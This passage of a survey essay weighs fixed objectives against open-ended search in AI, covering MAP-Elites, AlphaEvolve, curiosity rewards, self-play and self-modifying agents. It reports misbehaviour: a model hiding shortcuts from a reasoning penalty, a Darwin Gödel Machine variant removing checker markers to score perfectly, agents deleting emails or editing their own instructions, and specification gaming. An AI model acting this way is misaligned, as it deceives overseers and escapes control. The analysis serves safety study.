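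This looks like fracture, and it appears in models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, de Varda and colleagues were not testing that hypothesis, and they had no large network trained without a fixed objective for comparison, so their findings don't show whether the fixed objective is the cause.

Some networks trained on a fixed objective learn to separate the processes that produced their data. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers to predict the next token in artificial sequences. Five hidden processes together produced each sequence, and nothing in the data marked them as separate. Tracking one process takes two numbers, so tracking all five separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The transformers ended up using about 10, even when they had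 room for all 242. Early in training, they tended to separate the processes even when doing so made their predictions worse. The data were much tidier than human text, but developers use the same objective for language models.

Stanley and Lehman have since helped develop a remedy that keeps the fixed objective. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train one network on a task and a second network to compress the first one's internal activity. The first network learns both to do its task and to be easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. When they trained a network this way to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder, its neurons followed the butterfly's structure much better than those of an ordinary network.

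Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that uses only the numbers from 0 to 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. With the method, a small transformer needed about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps to learn to solve problems it had not seen. The researchers conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary for good representations. If the method also works in large models, poor representations would be due to how networks usually learn to reach a target rather than to having a target.

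### Keeping a score and protecting variety

A search can use novelty and a score together. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, novelty alone reached the exit fastest, but a combination of the two found more exact solutions. In 2015 he and Clune introduced MAP-Elites, a quality diversity algorithm, which compares each candidate only with others of its kind. The designer first divides the possible behaviours into cells. For a six-legged robot, the cells might record how much of the time each foot touches the ground, in five steps from 0% to 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

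1. Choose a robot from an occupied cell at random, and make a slightly altered copy.
2. Test the copy to find out which cell it belongs in and how fast it walks.
3. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it is faster than the robot already there.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet developed with Clune, Stanley, Lehman and Joost Huizinga, applies a similar idea to games where rewards are rare. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, and treats two as the same if very coarse versions of the screen match. It picks one, returns to it, and only then explores. In 2019 it averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero had scored 0. However, it could return to a situation by restoring a saved game instead of playing its way back, which a robot in a real building can't do. It also needed extra information from its designers to score on Pitfall.

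Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches among computer programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The programs are stored in an archive that borrows from MAP-Elites and keeps several separate populations, so one early success does not displace all the other programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969.

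*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) encourages variety through the reward. A language model writes programs for a single problem and learns from their scores by reinforcement learning. A small second network predicts how the model's internal state will change with each token. The model gets a bonus when that prediction is worse than usual and the token was not the one the model rated most likely. The weight of the bonus falls during training.

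CURIO's seven test problems all had fixed scorers. One was Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which involves dividing the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size. The aim is to choose the groups so that, when each number in the second is subtracted from each number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give a difference of −2 twice. The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} are better because their four differences are all distinct.

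CURIO did better than the same system without the bonus on five of six mathematical problems and equally well on the sixth, packing circles into a square. It also did better at removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Many of the gains were tiny. On Erdős's problem, where lower is better, the bonus improved the result of a model with 8 billion parameters from 0.380995 to 0.380932. A model about 29 times larger reached 0.380918 without the bonus, so the bonus gave the smaller model most of the improvement that came from the extra size. The largest gain was on a problem about Hadamard matrices, where the bonus improved the biggest model's result from 0.7846 to 0.9284.

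These are averages of three runs, and Feng and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. On some problems, the strongest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus. But the scorers were the same with and without the bonus, which suggests that the model had been relying too heavily on its score and that a moderate bonus for unfamiliarity was enough to help.

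### Two stated problems in mathematics

A mathematical problem can fix a question without supplying any score along the way. In November 2026, AI systems solved two such problems that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of one of them, VP ≠ VNP. The statement concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with first row a, b and second row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 matrix, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

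A day after those proofs appeared, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent describes how quickly the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. The method taught in schools has an exponent of 3, so multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 10¹² operations. With an exponent of 9/4, it takes about 10⁹, ignoring constant factors.

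People had set both targets long before. Leslie Valiant defined VP and VNP in the late 1970s as algebraic counterparts of P and NP, the classes in the best-known open problem in computer science. The question about matrices goes back to 1969, when Volker Strassen showed that two 2 × 2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices gives an exponent of log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2.

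The statement VP ≠ VNP already gave the answer, and only the proof was missing. The matrix problem was to find an exponent, which turned out not to be the one many had expected. A score that gave more points for a lower exponent would have rewarded the faster method that OpenAI published in October, but not the November proof that no method can do better. A search guided by that score would have kept looking for an exponent below 9/4 forever.

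Supporters of open-ended search can reply that the systems had learned from centuries of mathematics, most of it produced by people who were not thinking about these problems. Determinants, for example, came out of work on simultaneous equations in the seventeenth century. The two results therefore don't show that a system could get so far with only the question to guide it.

But much of human mathematics was directed at stated problems, and different people worked on different ones. According to the mathematician J. M. Landsberg, Strassen found his method while trying to prove that the ordinary one could not be beaten. His precise question didn't stop him from finding the opposite of what he expected. Mathematics as a whole had thousands of smaller objectives instead of a single one, much like the soup of programs that succeeded with 32 targets. Human experts also had those stepping stones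 for decades without solving either problem. AI systems working on a fixed question found what was still missing.

### Unforeseen ways to meet an objective

A system with a fixed objective can still find solutions its designers didn't expect. In specification gaming, for example, a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way that nobody foresaw. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

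Sometimes an unforeseen solution is a real discovery. One cell for the six-legged robot was for gaits in which no foot touches the ground, which the researchers assumed were impossible. MAP-Elites filled that cell too, with a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a less welcome case. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The number of shortcuts it discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could reduce the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training does not distinguish between the two.

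An objective rules out only the candidates that score badly, and a great many usually remain. That is why AlphaGo Zero could find moves nobody had taught it, and why people who build graders for language models have so many loopholes to close. But these surprises do not refute the argument from deception, which is that following an objective can lead a search away from its goal. The boat in CoastRunners earned points on its first lap of the lagoon and never had to get through a long stretch in which everything it tried lowered its score.

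### The question, the score and the method

A fixed question doesn't restrict what a system tries before it has a finished answer to check. The main drawback is that the system discards by-products. A Picbreeder visitor whose picture of an egg had turned into a teapot could carry on with the teapot, while a search for a better egg would have thrown it away. This is a serious loss when nobody knows what to ask for, but the mathematical results show that a system can still answer the question it was given.

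The evidence of harm is much stronger for a score used along the way, although the harm depends on how the search uses it. In one of the 2011 tests, a robot counted as novel if its distance from the exit was unlike that of other robots, whether nearer or further. This version solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when the search kept the robots nearest the exit. It did far worse than ordinary novelty search because it treated places on opposite sides of the exit as the same. Still, the distance score did less harm when it no longer directly decided which robots survived. The pixel scores for the skull also suggest that the harm depends on the search method, since gradient descent could follow such a score to the target and evolution could not.

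Fixing the method can help or hurt. Woolley and Stanley gave their search the correct network structure for the simplest picture, leaving it to find only the strengths of five connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 14. But they knew the correct structure only because they already had the solution. In Go, the network that learned to imitate human moves started out ahead, then lost to the program that had found its own moves. Designers who fix a method for an unsolved problem usually have to rely on what has worked for people so far, as the imitating network did.

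## Can a system set its own tasks and rewards?

AI systems answered the questions of Valiant and Strassen, and the fixed wording caused little trouble, but people had posed those questions. Researchers have also tried to have systems pose their own. Different methods automate the choice of the reward, the tasks and worlds, the way the agent learns, or even the agent's own program. Sutton's OaK, which is still a plan, would also create its own subproblems.

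### Curiosity as a reward

An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning, so nobody has to state what the agent should achieve. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, name two common versions, prediction error and learning progress. Both need a predictor, a part of the agent that guesses what it will sense next. If x is what the agent senses and x̂ is the guess, the reward for prediction error is

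r = (x − x̂)²

Learning progress is the amount by which the average error falls from one stretch of experience to the next:

r = (average error earlier) − (average error now)

Suppose a room contains a screen and a lamp. The screen turns white (1) or black (0) at random. The best guess is always 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25. The lamp lights up on every third step, and the agent gradually works this out. Its errors might develop as follows:

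| Steps spent watching | Screen: error | Screen: progress | Lamp: error | Lamp: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 101–200 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 201–300 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 301–400 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 401–500 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction error keeps getting 0.25 per step from the screen but less and less from the lamp, so it gets the most reward by staring at the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets nothing from the screen, because its error there never falls. It watches the lamp until it has learned the pattern, then looks for something else to learn.

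Rewarding learning progress has weaknesses too. The agent makes no progress on a task that is currently too hard, just as it makes none on the screen, so it has to keep checking whether the task has become learnable. It could be rewarded for learning something useless, such as the numbers in a telephone directory, until it had memorised them all. The designer must also decide how to divide experience into activities, because an agent that averaged its errors over the whole room could mistake progress on the lamp for progress on the screen.

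### Generated worlds and tasks

Curiosity guides an agent through a world that somebody else built. POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, also builds the worlds. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced it in 2019, with obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own neural network to control the walker, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with flat ground and an untrained network.
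2. Train each network for a while on its own course.
3. Copy the courses where the walker does well enough, with small random changes such as a wider gap or a taller stump.
4. Discard new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers. Of the rest, prefer those least like earlier courses.
5. Test walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
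6. Repeat, and retire the oldest courses when there are too many.

The fifth step lets a walker learn a skill in one place and use it in another. In one run, the walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on its knees. A copy moved to a course with small stumps, where kneeling didn't work, and learned to walk upright. It then returned to the flat ground and replaced the kneeling walker. More training on flat ground might never have produced an upright walk, because small changes to a good shuffle usually make the walker slower.

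Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, object that POET needs a great deal of computation and offers no clear way to reuse its walkers on unseen tasks. A later approach, unsupervised environment design, trains one agent to cope with many environments. It replaces POET's limits on difficulty with regret, which Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, define as

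regret = V(π*) − V(π)

Here V(π) is the average score of the agent's current policy in an environment, and V(π*) is the score of the best possible policy there. Suppose an agent scores 0 in two mazes. One has no way out, so the best possible score is also 0 and the regret is 0. In the other, a perfect agent would score 0.9, so the regret is 0.9. A designer who chose the mazes with the lowest scores could not tell these two apart and might train the agent on impossible mazes. The regret is also 0 in a maze that the agent has mastered.

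Nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze, so programs have to estimate it. One method uses the highest score the agent has reached there. If the agent once scored 0.9 but averages 0.2, the estimated regret is the difference, 0.7. If it has never found the exit, the estimate is 0, the same as for an impossible maze. Pantè and colleagues give an example of what such scores miss. A team of simulated soldiers in the game StarCraft lost every match but came close to winning, with several soldiers left against a single enemy. The researchers showed recordings to a model that takes in video and text, and it recommended more training on the same task. The win rate then rose to about 80%.

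Earlier work on environment design kept the task fixed. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues generated tasks and levels together, which is harder because most random pairs are impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level without doors. Agents trained on random pairs learned to solve almost none of the problems, while agents that concentrated on pairs with high regret did far better. One version started with single rooms containing one object and made harder problems only by editing easy ones. It eventually performed about as well as versions that started with complicated random problems. But every level consisted of keys, balls, squares and doors in six colours, so choosing problems by regret could find useful arrangements of these objects but could not add new kinds of object.

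OMNI-EPIC, from Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune, removes that limit by having a language model write the world as code. The model reads descriptions of tasks that the agent has already learned or failed, proposes a new one, such as crossing a moving bridge, and writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. A language model then compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. If the task passes, an agent trains on it by reinforcement learning, and the result goes into the archive that guides the next proposal.

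The word "interesting" replaces the formula used in the other methods. A language model would probably reject the telephone directory, because it has learned from human writing that people find memorising directories dull. The designers have therefore specified a great deal without writing it down. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that a model's idea of what is interesting can differ from what people value, and that the model may accept things that are new but uninformative or misleading.

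### Problems that a language model sets itself

A language model can also write problems for itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to play two roles, a proposer that writes programming puzzles and a solver that answers them. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 3, with 4 as the input and 11 as the output. The solver might have to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 11, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. For puzzles of the first two kinds, a round goes like this:

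1. The proposer sees a few earlier puzzles and writes a different program and an input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. It discards programs that fail, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs. Otherwise, the output completes the puzzle.
3. The solver attempts the puzzle, and the interpreter checks its answers.
4. Training updates the model in both roles.

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it gets 0 if every attempt fails. If the solver gets a puzzle right in one of eight attempts, s is 0.125 and the proposer gets 0.875. Four successes would give it 0.5, and eight would give it nothing. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours puzzles of moderate difficulty.

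With this approach, a model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in code, improved its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-chosen problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain came in mathematics, which the puzzles did not directly cover. Larger models gained more. But with a different starting model, Llama 3.1, training on human-chosen problems worked slightly better, with an average of 20.5 compared with 19.2 for self-made puzzles.

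Like R1-Zero, the model had already learned from human text and code, including what a reasonable program looks like. Training the proposer added little in a test on one model, where the full method scored 46.8 and a version that never trained the proposer scored 45.4. The proposer's ability to recognize a good puzzle seems to have come mostly from pretraining.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried a different reward for the proposer, highest for puzzles that the solver gets right half the time. This lowered final accuracy by 2%. They also gave the original and trained models many attempts at each test problem, as Yue and colleagues had done for other kinds of reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with few attempts, while the original models did slightly better with many, though the difference with many attempts was not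 statistically significant. Setting their own problems seems to have made the two small models tested more reliable without clearly extending what they could do.

Later work shows how much the method depends on the interpreter. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the interpreter's two functions, selecting puzzles for training and determining which answers earn a reward. In some runs, they rewarded answers for agreeing with each other instead of checking them with the interpreter. The solver answered each puzzle 16 times, and each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 that matched it, itself included. An answer that appeared 12 times earned 12/16 = 0.75 each time, while 16 identical wrong answers would each earn 1.

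With the filter on puzzles in place, even this poor reward raised accuracy from about 14% to 67%. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward Pu and colleagues tried, including one that checked answers against the interpreter. The proposer had begun to produce programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the machine, so the official answers to those puzzles were unreliable. Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a tiny language where every program has exactly one output. Without the filter, solvers whose answers were checked stayed near their starting level, while solvers that relied on agreement still collapsed. A system can therefore write its own exercises, but something outside it has to ensure that each one has a definite answer.

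That is harder without an interpreter to check answers. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that when copies of a model talk to one another for a long time, their conversations drift towards the same few patterns whatever the topic. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where no program can check the answers. Its proposer writes a question and a hint, and gets a higher reward the more the hint changes the other model's response. Very long hints could change the response without being useful, so the designers added a penalty for length. They also penalized repeated questions.

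*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer when training the solver on the proposed task would change it in the same direction as training it on a set of reference tasks. This method did better than Absolute Zero's in programming and mathematics, but it gives some of the choice of tasks back to whoever picks the references. In experiments with formal proofs, the proposer could learn to copy the reference tasks it saw, so the designers had to add a weight for novelty.

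### Rewards that have to survive

In Absolute Zero, designers wrote the formula for the reward. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, let a system invent the rewards too. It keeps a population of pairs, each consisting of a reward function, written as a short program, and a policy that has trained on it. It then scores every policy on every reward. The result is what they call a cross-fitness matrix. For a simulated running animal, a small one might look like this, with each column rescaled so that the best policy gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

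| | Reward for speed | Reward for height | Reward for smooth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained for speed | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Policy trained for height | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy trained for smooth running | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |

The system keeps a reward-policy pair only if the policy scores higher on that reward than every other policy in the population and also beats random behaviour. It would discard the pair for smooth running, because the policy trained for speed runs more smoothly than the one trained for smoothness. The smoothness reward was either too hard to learn in the time available or too similar to one the system already had.

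Two language-model roles then produce new rewards. The Planner uses the matrix to choose how many rewards to add, which survivors to build on and what each new reward should encourage. The Mutator turns each instruction into code. In one run the Planner specified a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", and the resulting policy learned to run backwards steadily.

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with a version without the Planner and with one that wrote each reward independently. They measured diversity by how differently the policies scored across the rewards. At the end, Habitats' diversity averaged 0.38 over four environments, about 1.8 times that of the version without the Planner and 2.5 times that of the version with independent rewards. But they scored each method's policies only on that method's own rewards, so the numbers aren't on a common scale.

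A fairer comparison uses ten new card-game tasks that the researchers fixed before evolution began. For each method, they froze 15 policies and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 games, the Habitats controller won about 62% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 games. The controllers for the two alternative methods won 53% and 47%. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to evolve the library of policies, which is worthwhile only if people reuse the library often enough. It also rests on three runs in one simple environment.

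Here too, a language model supplied much of the judgment about which games were interesting. Some of the invented card games rewarded prime numbers or divisibility, which are important in human mathematics but have no special role in the rules for moving cards. With Gemini 4 Argon as the language model, final diversity in the card game was 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

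### Learned rules and self-modifying programs

The agents in Habitats invent rewards but still learn by a method that people designed. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Silver, had a system discover the learning method in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025). A second network, the meta-network, takes in an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to adjust towards. It serves as the learning rule for many agents in many games. The system then changes the meta-network so that future agents will collect more reward, and repeats the process.

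Designers usually decide what an agent should predict, such as its future score. Oh and colleagues left some of the predictions without any set meaning, so that the meta-network could determine how they were used. The rule it discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed hand-designed methods on those games, including MuZero's, and also worked well on games that were not used to discover it. This is strong evidence for Clune's idea of automating the learning algorithm. However, people still supplied the games and the scores used to judge which rule was better.

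In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents rewrite their own code. Each agent is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions. The system picks an agent from an archive and has it examine its failures on programming tasks and edit its code. A new version that still works joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because it may lead to better versions later. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

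The language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing parents never changed. One variant was supposed to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools, but it got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on. *Hyperagents*, a successor from 2026, also lets the system edit the procedure that proposes changes, and extends the approach beyond programming to work such as reviewing papers. People still choose the tasks and how to evaluate them.

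### Does somebody always define progress?

The table sets out what each method handed over and what its designers kept.

| Method | What the system decides | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | What to pay attention to | Sensors, reward formula, division into activities |
| POET | Obstacle courses and their order | Body, kinds of obstacle, reward for moving forward, limits on difficulty |
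| Regret-based design | Levels, and sometimes tasks | Objects and commands, estimate of regret |
| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks, worlds and their rewards | Simulator, instructions, the language model's taste |
| Absolute Zero | Practice problems | Python, three kinds of puzzle, the filter, the rewards |
| Habitats | Reward functions | Bodies and physics, learning method, survival rule |
| Learned update rule | How an agent learns | Games and scores, the form of the rule |
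| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, tests, choice of parents |

Cloos and colleagues object that in earlier work on self-directed agents, an engineered signal or generator still defines progress. A designer who stops choosing tasks has to choose a rule for choosing them, and automating the choice of that rule would require another rule. They tried to avoid this regress by leaving out the engineered signal.

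In one experiment, a coding assistant controlled a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It received the message "Begin" and then automatic prompts to continue, with no task or score. Every hour the island returned to its original state, but the assistant kept its notes. Across thirteen runs of thirty hours each, it built towers, climbed hills, bowled with the rock and arranged cubes into constellations. In one run, it found that its juggling record depended on catches too quick to be genuine, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

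The agents also learned useful things. Cloos and colleagues later gave them specific goals and compared them with newcomers to the island. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in the middle of a jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the highest point instead of one. Some notes were harmful. One agent had written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that claim.

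The experiment shows that useful learning can happen without a reward during the run, but it does not escape the regress. A file on the agent's computer described the agent as curious, easily bored and keen to learn. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file, but designers had still shaped those agents through their language model, which was trained on human text and then on chosen tasks. The ideas of bowling and constellations came from that text. The tendency to play also varied with the model, and the strongest of three Claude models scored about five times as high as the weakest on the researchers' measures of play.

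The regress argument therefore seems correct for systems that people build, but it doesn't show that designers must specify much. A signal that rewards a walker for moving forward has to change when the agent gets a different body or task, while one that rewards any agent for learning can apply whether the agent is learning about a lamp, a language or a new branch of mathematics. A designer who replaces a thousand hand-picked tasks with one general rule has specified much less, even though the rule is still a choice. Biological evolution had no designer, and its only rule was that whatever survives and reproduces will persist. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that this rule seems to contain nothing about intelligence, though it led to human minds.

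A more general signal gives less guidance about which discoveries are worth making. A system rewarded for learning progress can earn reward by memorising a telephone directory as well as by studying a physics textbook, and evolution took billions of years. Methods that use a language model get useful results sooner by relying on human judgement. However, that judgement might also reject discoveries that people would not recognise as interesting, which is the kind of loss that worried Stanley and Lehman.

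### Control without a stated goal

If a system sets its own goals, it is hard to predict what it will pursue. Ecoffet and colleagues separate three things that designers might confuse: the ideal objective, which is what the designer hopes for; the explicit incentives, which are the pressures that drive the search; and the agent incentives, which are what the resulting agents pursue. Suppose a designer wants robots that repair buildings, and has simulated robots compete for electricity in a town where repairs earn power. The search would favour robots that keep running, and might produce robots whose goal is to hoard batteries.

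A fixed reward does not remove this problem, as the cases of specification gaming and Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton show. But a fixed reward is at least a direct attempt to describe the result the designer wants, while the incentives in open-ended search are a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to someone who regulates an economy rather than someone who designs a product.

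People can still judge that such a system has gone wrong. They can see that a robot has done harm by cutting off a hospital's electricity, even if it had no official objective. Sheth and colleagues therefore define safety by the expected harm of what a system produces, rather than by how far it departs from a goal. But without a specified objective, people lose a basis for predicting what the system will do. Anyone can predict that AlphaZero will play to win, even if its next move surprises a grandmaster, because winning is its specified objective.

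Sheth and colleagues also argue that a safety test soon goes out of date. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which an open-ended system never stops producing surprising results, so it could pass a test today and produce something dangerous next month. The conclusion is reasonable, but it does not follow from novelty alone. A program that kept designing surprising new wallpaper would be open-ended but harmless. The danger depends on what the system can affect, so a test of its permissions might stay valid longer than a test of what it produces.

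The examples come from OpenClaw, a personal agent that works through a user's own accounts. One agent began deleting a user's emails after an instruction to ask first had dropped out of its working memory. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file describing its behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks. These agents were not open-ended in the formal sense, but the second case is relevant because an agent that can edit its own instructions can drift away from what its owner approved.

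Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They cite the rapid growth of OpenClaw's add-on library, in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This example shows that safety work can fall behind, but it doesn't show that this is inevitable. Better checking methods could in principle allow more novelty at the same level of risk, as computer-checked proofs do in mathematics.

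Supporters of open-endedness take the risks seriously and offer several replies. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that freedom from a fixed objective might sometimes be an advantage. A superintelligent agent devoted to making paperclips would be disastrous because nothing could divert it from that aim. People, however, have used reason to question the drives that evolution gave them, and they value things such as justice and art that do little to maximise reproduction. Open-ended search might also produce agents that think beyond their original incentives.

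The comparison is less reassuring for designers, because they would be in the position of evolution, and humans have set aside the incentives evolution gave them. An agent that reflected on its goals might come to share human values, or it might discard the goals that protected people. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome could depend on how human morality evolved and on whether other agents would be likely to develop something similar.

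Hughes and colleagues put more weight on keeping people involved. They imagine people and AI systems building on each other's discoveries, with each exchange a chance to add a safety method. They also suggest treating open-ended search as an aggressive kind of exploration, so that existing techniques for safe exploration and for limiting an agent's side effects might apply. Sheth and colleagues agree that people should monitor and filter what the system produces, but note that people can't inspect everything when the output becomes too large or complex. They propose lightweight automatic monitors that pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. Open-ended methods can also help by searching for unusual situations in which another system fails.

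Restricting where a system can act is a more immediate safeguard. Cloos and colleagues recommend playgrounds, which are isolated worlds where everything is recorded, and say that a car should not improvise on the road. Bolouri and colleagues want human approval before anyone uses invented objectives outside a simulation, along with reliable ways to stop the system and undo its changes. Absolute Zero suggests that a harmless-looking task is not enough to ensure safety. While training on programming puzzles, its Llama version wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single strange passage is weak evidence of what a model would do, but the reward checked only formats and answers, so it did not discourage such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems of this kind still need oversight.

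How far designers can steer an open-ended process is partly an empirical question, and past attempts to control living things have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, but people who released cane toads in Australia to control pests caused great ecological damage without reducing the pests. Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring designers' control in small simulations. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy it many times and let each copy continue with different random events. If the copies ended up with similar agents, designers would have some basis for predicting what the process produces. They could then change the incentives slightly and see whether the agents changed as intended.
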